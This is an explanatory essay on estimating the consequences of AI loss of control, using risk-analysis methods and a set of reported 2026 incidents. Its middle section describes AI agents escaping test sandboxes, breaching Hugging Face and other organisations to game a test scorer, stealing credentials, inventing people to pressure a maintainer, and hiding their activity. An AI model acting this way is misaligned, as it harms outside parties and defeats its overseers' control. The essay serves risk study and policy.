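# Reasoning about unquantifiable consequences of known catastrophic risks from advanced AI

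## What does it mean to know a risk but not its consequences?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks with little human direction, for instance by writing and running code, sending messages or spending money. Researchers call an agent misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen without malice. If a developer rewards an agent for passing software tests, training may produce a system that tampers with the tests, because tampering brings the same reward as good code. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, note that an aim learned wrongly in training may become apparent only in real-world use.

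Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Definitions differ on whether people could later regain control, and the loss can be gradual. A clear example is a misaligned agent that copies itself onto computers its developer cannot reach and continues working there.

An engineer can describe this hazard, or source of possible harm, in some detail, including how the agent came by its aims, what access it had and how it got out. But there is no accepted method for estimating how much harm would follow. The developer might find the copies within a day, delete them and pay a cleanup bill. The loss could also be much larger, since even ordinary software faults have caused large losses. In 2012, a glitch in new trading software, which had no aims of its own, cost the firm Knight Capital Group $440 million in one day. Some researchers argue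 that a sufficiently capable system could resist every attempt to stop it and cause human extinction.

### The missing term

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave risk analysis a definition that is still in wide use. The two engineers held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*. Each scenario has a probability, *p*, and a measure of damage, *x*. The risk is then the whole list of triplets:

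R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" distinguishes risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a large liner. A footnote formally defines a hazard as a list of scenarios and the damage from each, without the probabilities included in the definition of risk. By that standard, people who say they understand the hazard of a misaligned agent claim too much, because they can list scenarios but don't know the damage each would cause.

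Missing damage estimates weaken a risk analysis more than missing probabilities do. Kaplan and Garrick ordered scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, added up the probabilities of every scenario at least that bad. Plotting these sums gives a risk curve, which shows the chance of a loss of any given size or worse. They insisted on the curve because the common formula "probability times consequence" gives one expected death for both a certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, and few people would treat those alike. An analyst without probabilities can still rank the scenarios by damage, but one without damage estimates cannot draw the curve's damage axis. For a misaligned agent, the damage could fall anywhere from no harm to the death of everyone, and that range doesn't rule out any outcome.

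Where the damage is uncertain, Kaplan and Garrick replaced the single figure *x* with a probability distribution over possible damages. They applied this even when data are scarce, because they took probability to be a measure of a person's state of knowledge and saw no other tool to use when data run out. They defined the measure by a physical standard, in which someone draws blindfolded from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. "Probability 0.632" means the confidence a person feels that the coupon will be number 632 or lower. A person who claims to have no idea whether an escaped agent would kill more than a million people can compare that prospect with a draw from the basket and arrive at a probability.

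If that is right, no consequence is unquantifiable, and analysts use the word only when they have not tried to quantify one. But the argument depends on Kaplan and Garrick's explicit axiom that, for any two uncertain statements, it makes sense to say that one is more likely or that they are equally likely.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. A champagne maker who knows what share of bottles burst each year faces a risk and can enter the breakages as a cost. An entrepreneur deciding whether to found a new kind of business faces uncertainty, because there are no similar cases to count. Most of what people now call AI risk is uncertainty in Knight's sense. "Risk" is now commonly used for both, and it covers both below.

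John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, arguing that only some probabilities have numerical values and that some pairs of probabilities cannot even be ranked. In a 1937 article, he gave the examples of the prospect of a European war, and the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, and wrote that there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability on such matters. The basket of coupons rests on the axiom that any two probabilities can be ranked, which Keynes denied. A careful person may be unable to say whether a billion deaths from an escaped agent is more likely than drawing a coupon numbered 50 or lower, and if pressed for a number, might give quite a different one next week.

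Kaplan and Garrick held as an axiom that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same assessment. Willis and colleagues report that published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent, although the forecasters draw on much the same public history. A defender of the axiom can correctly reply that no two forecasters share all their background knowledge, but this means that the axiom seldom guarantees agreement where people most want it.

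Policy analysts call this predicament deep uncertainty. Under the standard definition, given in 2003 by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities of the main unknowns, or the value of the outcomes. A misaligned agent raises all three problems. There is no accepted model of how an escape turns into harm, and no record from which to estimate the probabilities. People also disagree about how to value the outcomes, such as whether a permanent loss of human authority in which nobody dies is better or worse than a disaster that kills millions and then ends.

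Willis and colleagues use "deep uncertainty" somewhat loosely, for conditions in which probability estimates are imprecise at best and people understand the consequences of their actions imperfectly. They use "recognized ignorance" for conditions in which even the possible outcomes cannot be identified. They also call uncertainty that research could reduce "aleatory" and uncertainty about the unknowable "epistemic". Most writers on risk do nearly the reverse, using "aleatory" for irreducible chance and "epistemic" for a lack of knowledge that study may remedy.

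### Four cases

Knowing the odds of a loss is different from knowing its size. A player who bets on a single number at roulette knows both. The wheel has 37 pockets, so the player loses 36 spins out of 37 on average, and each loss is the stake.

Nuclear war comes close to having unknown odds and known losses. Estimates of its likelihood span most of the range from 0 to 100%, while scientists understand the direct effects of the weapons well. The indirect effects, such as damage to ecosystems, are harder to predict.

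Uncertainty about losses is easiest to see when the event has already happened. Suppose a developer confirms that a misaligned agent has copied itself to outside computers. The probability of an escape is now one, but the developer still does not know whether the incident will set work back a week or do irreparable damage. A better forecast of escapes would not have resolved that uncertainty.

Unknown unknowns are events that nobody has thought of, so we can identify examples only in hindsight. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, nobody foresaw that they could damage the ozone layer. Scientists identified the mechanism in 1974.

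The subject here is unknown losses and the unknown odds that usually accompany them. Unknown unknowns are formally a different problem, but the boundary is not sharp because, as Kaplan and Garrick observed, every scenario on a list is really a category. "Pipe break" in a reactor includes breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. "A misaligned agent escapes control" is a far broader category, and it surely includes courses of events that nobody has imagined. The same ignorance can therefore be described as a known scenario with an unknown loss, if an analyst lists the category as one scenario, or as missing scenarios, if the analyst splits it into a hundred.

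Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category, "other", to the table of scenarios to cover any not yet thought of. They treated its probability like any other, as something to infer from evidence, in this case that no such scenario has happened so far. This evidence is stronger the longer the record. If some unforeseen type of disaster strikes at random with an average frequency of φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). For a disaster that happens once in twenty years on average, the chance of seeing none in five years is about 78 per cent, so five years without one is very weak evidence against it. A reactor industry with many plants accumulates experience much faster, whereas highly capable AI agents are only a few years old. The method also yields at most a frequency. It can't estimate the damage for "other", because a disaster that has never occurred has left no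 damage to measure.

### Catastrophic and existential outcomes

Definitions of the most severe risks vary. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the law that led to the RAND study, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". One paper submitted to the United Nations disaster-reduction office instead set the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and legal thresholds for catastrophe are different again. A number alone is not enough to define such a risk. Willis and colleagues point out that cardiovascular disease kills more than 20 million people a year but is not seen as a threat to civilisation, so the definition must implicitly refer to a new and sudden event.

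An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The Act mentions only extinction. The broader definition originated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it matters for AI because it would include a world in which people survived under the lasting control of machines.

A catastrophe is existential if humanity could not recover from it. Humanity could in principle rebuild after any other catastrophe, even one that killed a large part of the population. But Willis and colleagues have low confidence in anyone's understanding of whether a collapsed civilisation would recover, so someone living through a disaster might be unable to tell whether it was existential. History gives little help because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species*, an outcome so extreme would require events that have been very improbable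 in the past or have no precedent.

### Asteroids and AI in the RAND assessment

The RAND study compared six dangers: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. In its chapters, asteroid risk is the easiest of these for analysts to estimate and AI risk is the hardest.

Willis and colleagues could estimate both how often asteroids strike and how much damage they would do. An object about 30 metres across, enough to devastate a city, arrives roughly once a century. One of about 300 metres could devastate a country and arrives every 100,000 years or so, and one of about 3,000 metres would bring global devastation roughly every 10 million years. Estimates of these intervals have an error of about a factor of two. For a hypothetical asteroid of 60 to 80 metres striking near a medium-sized American city, the study reproduces a probability distribution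 of the number of people affected, which is the kind of distribution over *x* that Kaplan and Garrick had in mind. The expected death toll is in the tens of thousands.

The consequences of an asteroid impact are hard to estimate, but more observation reduces the uncertainty. NASA's *Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (2025) warns of large uncertainties at every stage, from the object's size and properties to where it strikes and the damage it does. The odds for a particular object can also shift by orders of magnitude. Victoria Heath reported that astronomers had given asteroid 2024 YR4, some 40 to 80 metres across, a 2.8 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and that new telescope observations then cut the figure to 0.001 per cent. Astronomers know which quantities they are missing and have instruments to measure them, and observing an asteroid does not change its course.

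Willis and colleagues gave no comparable figures for AI. They called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe deeply uncertain, partly because it depends on what people decide about the safety and use of the systems. They found little empirical evidence about either likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modelling to use instead. They doubted that polling experts would help with a risk so new. They judged that comparing the six dangers mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed, and organised the study around processes, consequences, possible actions and the quality of the evidence. Besides deaths, they counted ecosystem instability, societal instability and the loss of human capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, as damage. This leaves more unknown about AI's consequences, since an analyst who cannot estimate the deaths now has three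 more quantities to estimate.

The 2024 study found inadequate evidence that AI's effects on existing dangers would add up to a global catastrophe within the period it covered. That judgement predates much of the present record of incidents, and because it rests on a lack of evidence, it sets no upper limit on the harm. The study's table of countermeasures reflects this. Under response and recovery, it lists evacuations and coordinated planetary defence for asteroids, but the entry for AI is "not applicable", on the ground that the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

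## What can past incidents tell us about far larger ones?

In 2024, the RAND team found little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk. More emerged in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in a series of incidents broke into computers that nobody had asked them to attack, at several companies and at least one government agency. Each incident did limited harm. Analysts who use these incidents to reason about a loss of control that might be millions of times worse have to extrapolate far beyond them.

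### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products, in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

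Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were trying to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and analysed the transcripts largely with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

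According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never entered the live software. On OpenAI's own network, an agent planted doctored software, and OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran it. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

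The disclosure prompted Anthropic to look back through 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model had broken into the real systems of one of three organisations. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers within about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

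The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar conduct in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises across seven models, with the internet open and the developers' filters against misuse switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. A few of the actions had limited effects outside the test, but AISI found no resulting harm.

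An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. On 18 June, the agent was looking up public spending on medicines when the site denied it some information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it got round the restriction, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and the portal holds no individual patient data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that the government's systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, by an email to a public mailbox. Three other Australian agencies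 may also have been affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) has since reported emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra.

### Scoring a near miss

Nuclear regulators also have few disasters to learn from, and they make up for it partly by studying smaller events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme of precursor analysis since 1979. Its analysts estimate how likely an incident at a power plant was to end in damage to the reactor core, given everything that had already gone wrong. An incident scores high if only one or two further failures would have damaged the core and those failures were likely.

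Suppose a storm cuts a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. The analyst treats both failures as certain, because they happened. Suppose also that the second generator fails on one start in 20, and that if it fails, the only pump that can still cool the core fails one time in 50. The conditional probability of core damage is 1/20 × 1/50, or one in 1,000. A real analysis adds up many such paths. The Commission calls an event a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a cavity almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The core was unharmed, but analysts scored the cavity and the plant's other faults at about six in 1,000.

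Generators and pumps have long service records, which give the analyst a failure rate for each step. To apply the method to the Hugging Face attack, an analyst must first choose an end state, since there is no agreed equivalent of core damage. One option is malicious software that responders cannot remove from many Hugging Face users' computers. At least four more things would have had to go wrong for the attack to reach that state.

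| Further failure needed | What happened in July 2026 | Missing probability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code enters the live software | The agents' proposed change closed without entering it | That a similar change gets through |
| Users install it before anyone notices | Did not arise | That it spreads faster than defenders react |
| Agents use their access to do lasting damage | They were after a test score | That agents with such access have a more harmful aim |
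| Responders fail to remove them | OpenAI deleted their accounts and rebuilt servers | That removal fails against these or more capable agents |

If each of the four probabilities could lie anywhere between 1 and 50 per cent, the score could be anything from one in 100 million to about six in 100, and picking the middle of that range would be a guess. Multiplying the probabilities also requires each one to assume that the earlier failures have already happened. Agents that have already beaten one set of defenders may be more likely than average to beat the next, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

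The third row has no counterpart in a reactor, because components such as pumps have no aims. The agents stopped short of worse damage partly because it would not have helped them with the test. This kind of protection differs from a barrier that held, and nobody can test it by counting how often barriers hold.

More data would help with some of the rows. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Enough of these reports could show how often reviewers catch malicious code, but not yet how often responders fail to remove an entrenched agent, because the incidents described above all ended before that point.

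Even a complete calculation would not show how large the disaster would be. Core damage occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011, but contamination kept people away from their homes for years only at Fukushima. Nuclear analysts estimate the release of radioactive material and the resulting harm in separate, later stages. In Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, a precursor score gives the probability *p* of a scenario but not its damage *x*.

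### What 122 runs can rule out

A simpler approach ignores the chain of failures and counts runs. None of AISI's 122 runs ended in catastrophe. If every run carries the same chance *p* of a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the largest *p* that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of so clean a record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

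Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. With 122 runs, 3/n is about 2.5 per cent, so an analyst can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of catastrophe per run is no higher than that.

This is a weak guarantee, because at the upper limit 10,000 runs would produce about 250 catastrophes, and the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack launched tens of thousands of agents. Anthropic's 141,006 runs lower the limit to about one in 47,000, on the same assumptions. Much stricter limits soon become impractical to establish. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by the rule of three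 alone, an operator would need three billion flight hours without such a failure. Navaie offers aviation as an analogy rather than a target, because AI lacks the well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that make such a number meaningful.

AISI's runs also break the rule's assumptions. They were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the limit would rise to about 10 per cent. The runs did not all involve the same system, either. Mythos 5, which took nearly all the unsanctioned actions, accounted for 43 runs, so the limit for that model alone is about 7 per cent.

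The runs may not represent ordinary use either. AISI had deliberately removed protections that public products have, and some of its instructions misled agents into thinking they could not solve the task within its limits. Both probably made bad conduct more common than it would be in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the July test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product. On the other hand, an exercise lasting a few days can't cover the range of tasks that people give agents. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can establish how likely a general-purpose system is to fail, because the situations it may face are effectively unlimited.

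If all these problems went away and AISI had run a million independent, representative trials, the rule would put a very low upper limit on how often a catastrophe happens. We still couldn't use it to distinguish a catastrophe that kills a thousand people from one that kills everyone, because it only counts whether one occurred.

### Why small events extrapolate badly

Past incidents may be a weaker guide to future ones for AI than for nuclear reactors, because AI developers replace their models every few months, while a reactor stays much the same. The three Claude models in Anthropic's review behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it, but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. This looks like progress, but Anthropic cautions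 that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend.

A better-behaved model may also be more dangerous. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) discusses Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected users in April, as both its best-aligned model to date and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more harm when it fails. Expected loss could therefore rise while the number of incidents falls, and the incident count alone would not show the rise.

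Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Verma and Tkeshelashvili add that this suspicion was especially common in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, including those about resisting shutdown. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, the results make it look safer than it is. But in Anthropic's three breaches, models attacked real companies largely because they mistook them for part of an exercise, and they might have behaved better had they known the companies were real. The direction of the bias is therefore unclear, which makes it hard to correct for.

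The size of a loss also depends on what an agent's target is connected to. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published reached a security company that the model had not identified. The company's scanner installed the package automatically, and the model used the credentials this gave it to get further into the company's systems. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. An incident report describes only one route through such connections, at one time. Electricity grids, payment systems and hospitals all depend on shared software, so the same conduct could cause anything from a nuisance to a disaster, depending on where it happens.

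In 2026, responders could undo much of what the agents did. They replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt servers, and OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible. But no one can take back data that strangers have copied, and some conceivable harms, above all deaths, are permanent. We can learn very little about permanent harms from repairable incidents.

Future incidents can also be worse than the worst one so far. In *Antifragile* (2012), Nassim Taleb gave the name "Lucretius problem" to the mistake of treating the worst past event as a rough upper limit, after the Roman poet's remark that a fool believes the tallest mountain in the world is the tallest one he has seen. The operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that hit in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

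The largest past loss is a poor upper limit for future losses, even when the underlying risk stays the same. If losses come independently from one fixed distribution, every loss in a series has the same chance of being the largest. The chance that the next one will exceed all *n* before it is therefore 1/(n + 1). If we count the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three breaches, the Medicare intrusion and AISI's exercise as six events, the chance is one in seven. The true figure is probably higher, because AI agents are becoming more capable and have access to more systems. The formula does not show how far a new record would exceed the old one, which is one reason analysts also work from imagined scenarios.

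### Rising warning levels

Intelligence agencies have long dealt with threats that have no useful track record by watching for signs that one is approaching. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, applied this practice to AI in February 2026. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, or pursuing hidden aims while appearing to comply;
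- manipulation of people or of other AI systems;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as money, access or computing power;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an aim that worked in training but is wrong in a new setting;
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment over successive deployments.

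IST distinguishes an indicator, which is a theoretical sign of a behaviour, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The indications then determine a warning level. The last column below is an interpretation of what each step adds.

| Level | Condition | What raises the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators observed | – |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Someone observes the behaviour |
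| 2 | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings on one indicator | It appears in real use |
| 3 | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern | It recurs |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | It causes harm and is harder to detect |
| 5 | Control mechanisms compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale | People cannot stop it |

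AISI's worst case is hard to place on the scale because it happened during a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agent's conduct had marks of Level 4. The agent deceived people, tried to manipulate a maintainer and created accounts without permission, which are three indicators in one case. When someone publicly challenged its proposed code, it also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The scale is based on the assumption that conduct gets worse as it moves from the laboratory into use, but in 2026 some of the worst conduct came from tests whose effects reached the outside world.

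In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the scale's designers, calls its steps "severity levels" and says that the move from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Reversibility matters to severity, but the published definition of Level 4 doesn't mention it. Levels 1 to 3 concern where and how often people have seen a behaviour. Harm becomes a criterion only at Level 4, and the scale of harm only at Level 5. The definitions contain no probabilities, so a government can't use a rise from Level 2 to Level 3 to work out whether disaster has become twice or ten times as likely.

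Up to Level 3, the scale largely measures how visible breaches are. Anthropic's earliest breaches happened in April, but the company discovered them in July, after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search. If it had not searched, those breaches would not have raised the warning level. A developer that improves its monitoring may therefore raise the level while making its systems safer, and agents that learned to hide their conduct would lower it. A government could still use the levels to decide when to demand an investigation, as long as it did not treat a low level as proof of safety.

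### Contained incidents and biased samples

A sceptic can find the incidents of 2026 reassuring. None is known to have killed anyone, and ordinary precautions did much to limit the harm. A maintainer rejected suspicious code. The public software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's package. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the alarm, and Hugging Face noticed the July attack and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part.

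OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running on the test. Anthropic regards its own breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and expects tighter controls to help. On this view, the incidents resemble the early accidents of other technologies, which did modest harm and which engineers learned from. Developers have since changed their emergency plans.

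The record of warnings before July is less reassuring. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm and responders traced the activity to a test, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. AISI wrote that, in its case, the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. These examples are much stronger evidence that people can recover from an intrusion than that they can prevent one.

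The sample of past incidents also excludes any that caused human extinction, because no one would be left to study them. Suppose that one in ten escapes by a highly capable agent ended in extinction. Anyone able to study the history of escapes would still find only those that humanity survived. A record with no extinctions is therefore compatible with a wide range of risks.

This argument applies in full only to disasters that leave nobody to record them, though people sometimes stretch it further. An attack by AI agents that killed 10,000 people or shut down a country's banks would leave millions of witnesses, so the absence of such an event is real evidence about how likely one is, though it comes from only a few years of experience with much weaker agents. For these intermediate disasters, the more serious bias is that we know only about incidents that left traces somebody eventually examined.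 The government didn't notice the Medicare intrusion for almost three months, and the organisations that Anthropic reached learned of their breaches from Anthropic. An agent skilled enough to do far greater damage might also be better at leaving no traces.

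## How can severity be graded when it cannot be measured?

Past incidents give little idea of how bad a far larger loss of control would be. People can still rank possible outcomes, as patients do when they rate pain from 0 to 10. A seven is worse than a four, though nobody can say how much worse. Researchers have tried this with AI disasters by pricing scenarios that others had written and by asking experts to sort harms into levels.

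### Pricing imagined disasters

The dollar method comes from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their testers and pursue hidden aims. The researchers reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for scenarios, meaning passages that told how an outcome came about or gave a detailed causal argument for it, and kept the 40 that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described an outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its cost. They based half of the estimates on existing figures for a similar disaster and roughly calculated the rest themselves.

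Stix and colleagues wanted to grade each scenario on two dimensions, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Interrupting it means both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping any process it has already set off. They compare this to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence is different from irreversibility. A missile strike might have low persistence because it is over in an hour, even though the deaths it causes are permanent.

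They used economic cost as a stand-in for both dimensions. A disaster usually costs more when it hurts more people, and studies of blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises suggest that it also costs more when it lasts longer. To fit losses of very different sizes on one chart, they turned each dollar figure into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62, because its base-10 logarithm is about 9.15, which is 62% of the logarithm of $550 trillion, about 14.74. The last column below gives the score for each of the 12 estimates.

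| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of total world wealth and an older estimate using $50,000 per life | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
| An AI system releases a virus that kills 25 to 35 per cent of humanity | $50,000 per death | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Automated companies that people struggle to shut down cause decades of hardship | First three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
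| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| A security system locks people out of US infrastructure | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| AI-directed forces escalate a conflict between the US and China | Trade losses from a war over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Systems managing electricity grids impose blackouts | Value of undelivered electricity over three months | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
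| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | One year of extra US medical costs | $6.3 billion | 66 |
| An AI system steals money and uses it for bribes | "Billions" in the story, taken as $3 billion | $3 billion | 64 |

A footnote in the study gives the lowest cost of any scenario as $30 billion, which would score about 71, but the appendix lists the $3 billion theft.

Stix and colleagues then divided the range into three degrees:

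- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage or suffering that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events of maximum severity that are also permanent, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues put the line between Deviation and Bounded at $1.4 billion. They took the figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues found no published figure for an existential catastrophe, so the line between Bounded and Strict on their chart is an illustration. Apollo Research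 describes its taxonomy as approximate.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded, four are Strict and none is a Deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not use "loss of control" for small events. The evidence for this is thin, because they chose works that discuss the implications of future AI, and few people write detailed scenarios about minor mishaps. Half of the scenarios also came from just two of the works. The cheapest scenarios barely qualify as Bounded. The email estimate assumes that one more American adult in every 100 develops an anxiety disorder. If it were one in 500, the cost would be about $1.3 billion and the scenario would be a Deviation.

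Real events fit the category for which the literature had no examples. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database against instructions, and an OpenAI agent that bought a user eggs for $31 without asking. The breaches of 2026 probably belong there too, since their known damage was limited. On this view, they were not strictly losses of control, but they may have been early warnings of one.

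### Eggs and extinction on one scale

On the logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in loss adds about 6.8 points, whether the loss grows from $10 to $100 or from $10 trillion to $100 trillion. The eggs score 10, a loss of $23 million scores 50, and Knight Capital's $440 million trading glitch scores 59. Everything from a $1.4 billion incident to the end of humanity falls within the top 38 points. Someone who read the scores as percentages would conclude that the glitch was more than half as bad as extinction.

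The logarithmic scale keeps smaller harms visible. On a linear scale with extinction at 100, the $5.5 trillion conflict would score 1, and the theft and the email assistant would both be indistinguishable from zero. But distances on the logarithmic chart are not proportional to differences in harm, and uncertainty looks smaller than it is. The estimate for the infrastructure lockout runs from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, a twentyfold range that takes up only nine points.

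Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes of the chart, so every scenario falls on the diagonal. They note this in a footnote and consider the two measures nearly equivalent for these 12 cases. The email scenario is a clear exception, because the harm to each person is mild but the pattern goes unnoticed for years. A violent event that ends quickly would be the reverse. A government would want to know which of these it faced, because it would need a way to switch the system off in the first case and hospitals in the second.

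The cost assigned to extinction rests on arbitrary choices, though it looks more secure than the other costs because all four extinction scenarios share it. Half of it is the world's total wealth, which nobody would be left to own. The other half values each human life at $50,000, whereas US government agencies commonly use more than $10 million when they weigh the benefits of safety rules. At $10 million each, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion and score about 115 on a scale meant to end at 100.

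The monetary estimates also leave out much of the harm. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) points out that writers on AI risk often neglect second-order effects, such as political breakdown after mass unemployment. The blackout scenario describes public unrest and threats of war, but its estimate counts only the undelivered electricity, and the estimate for the US–China conflict leaves out the fighting.

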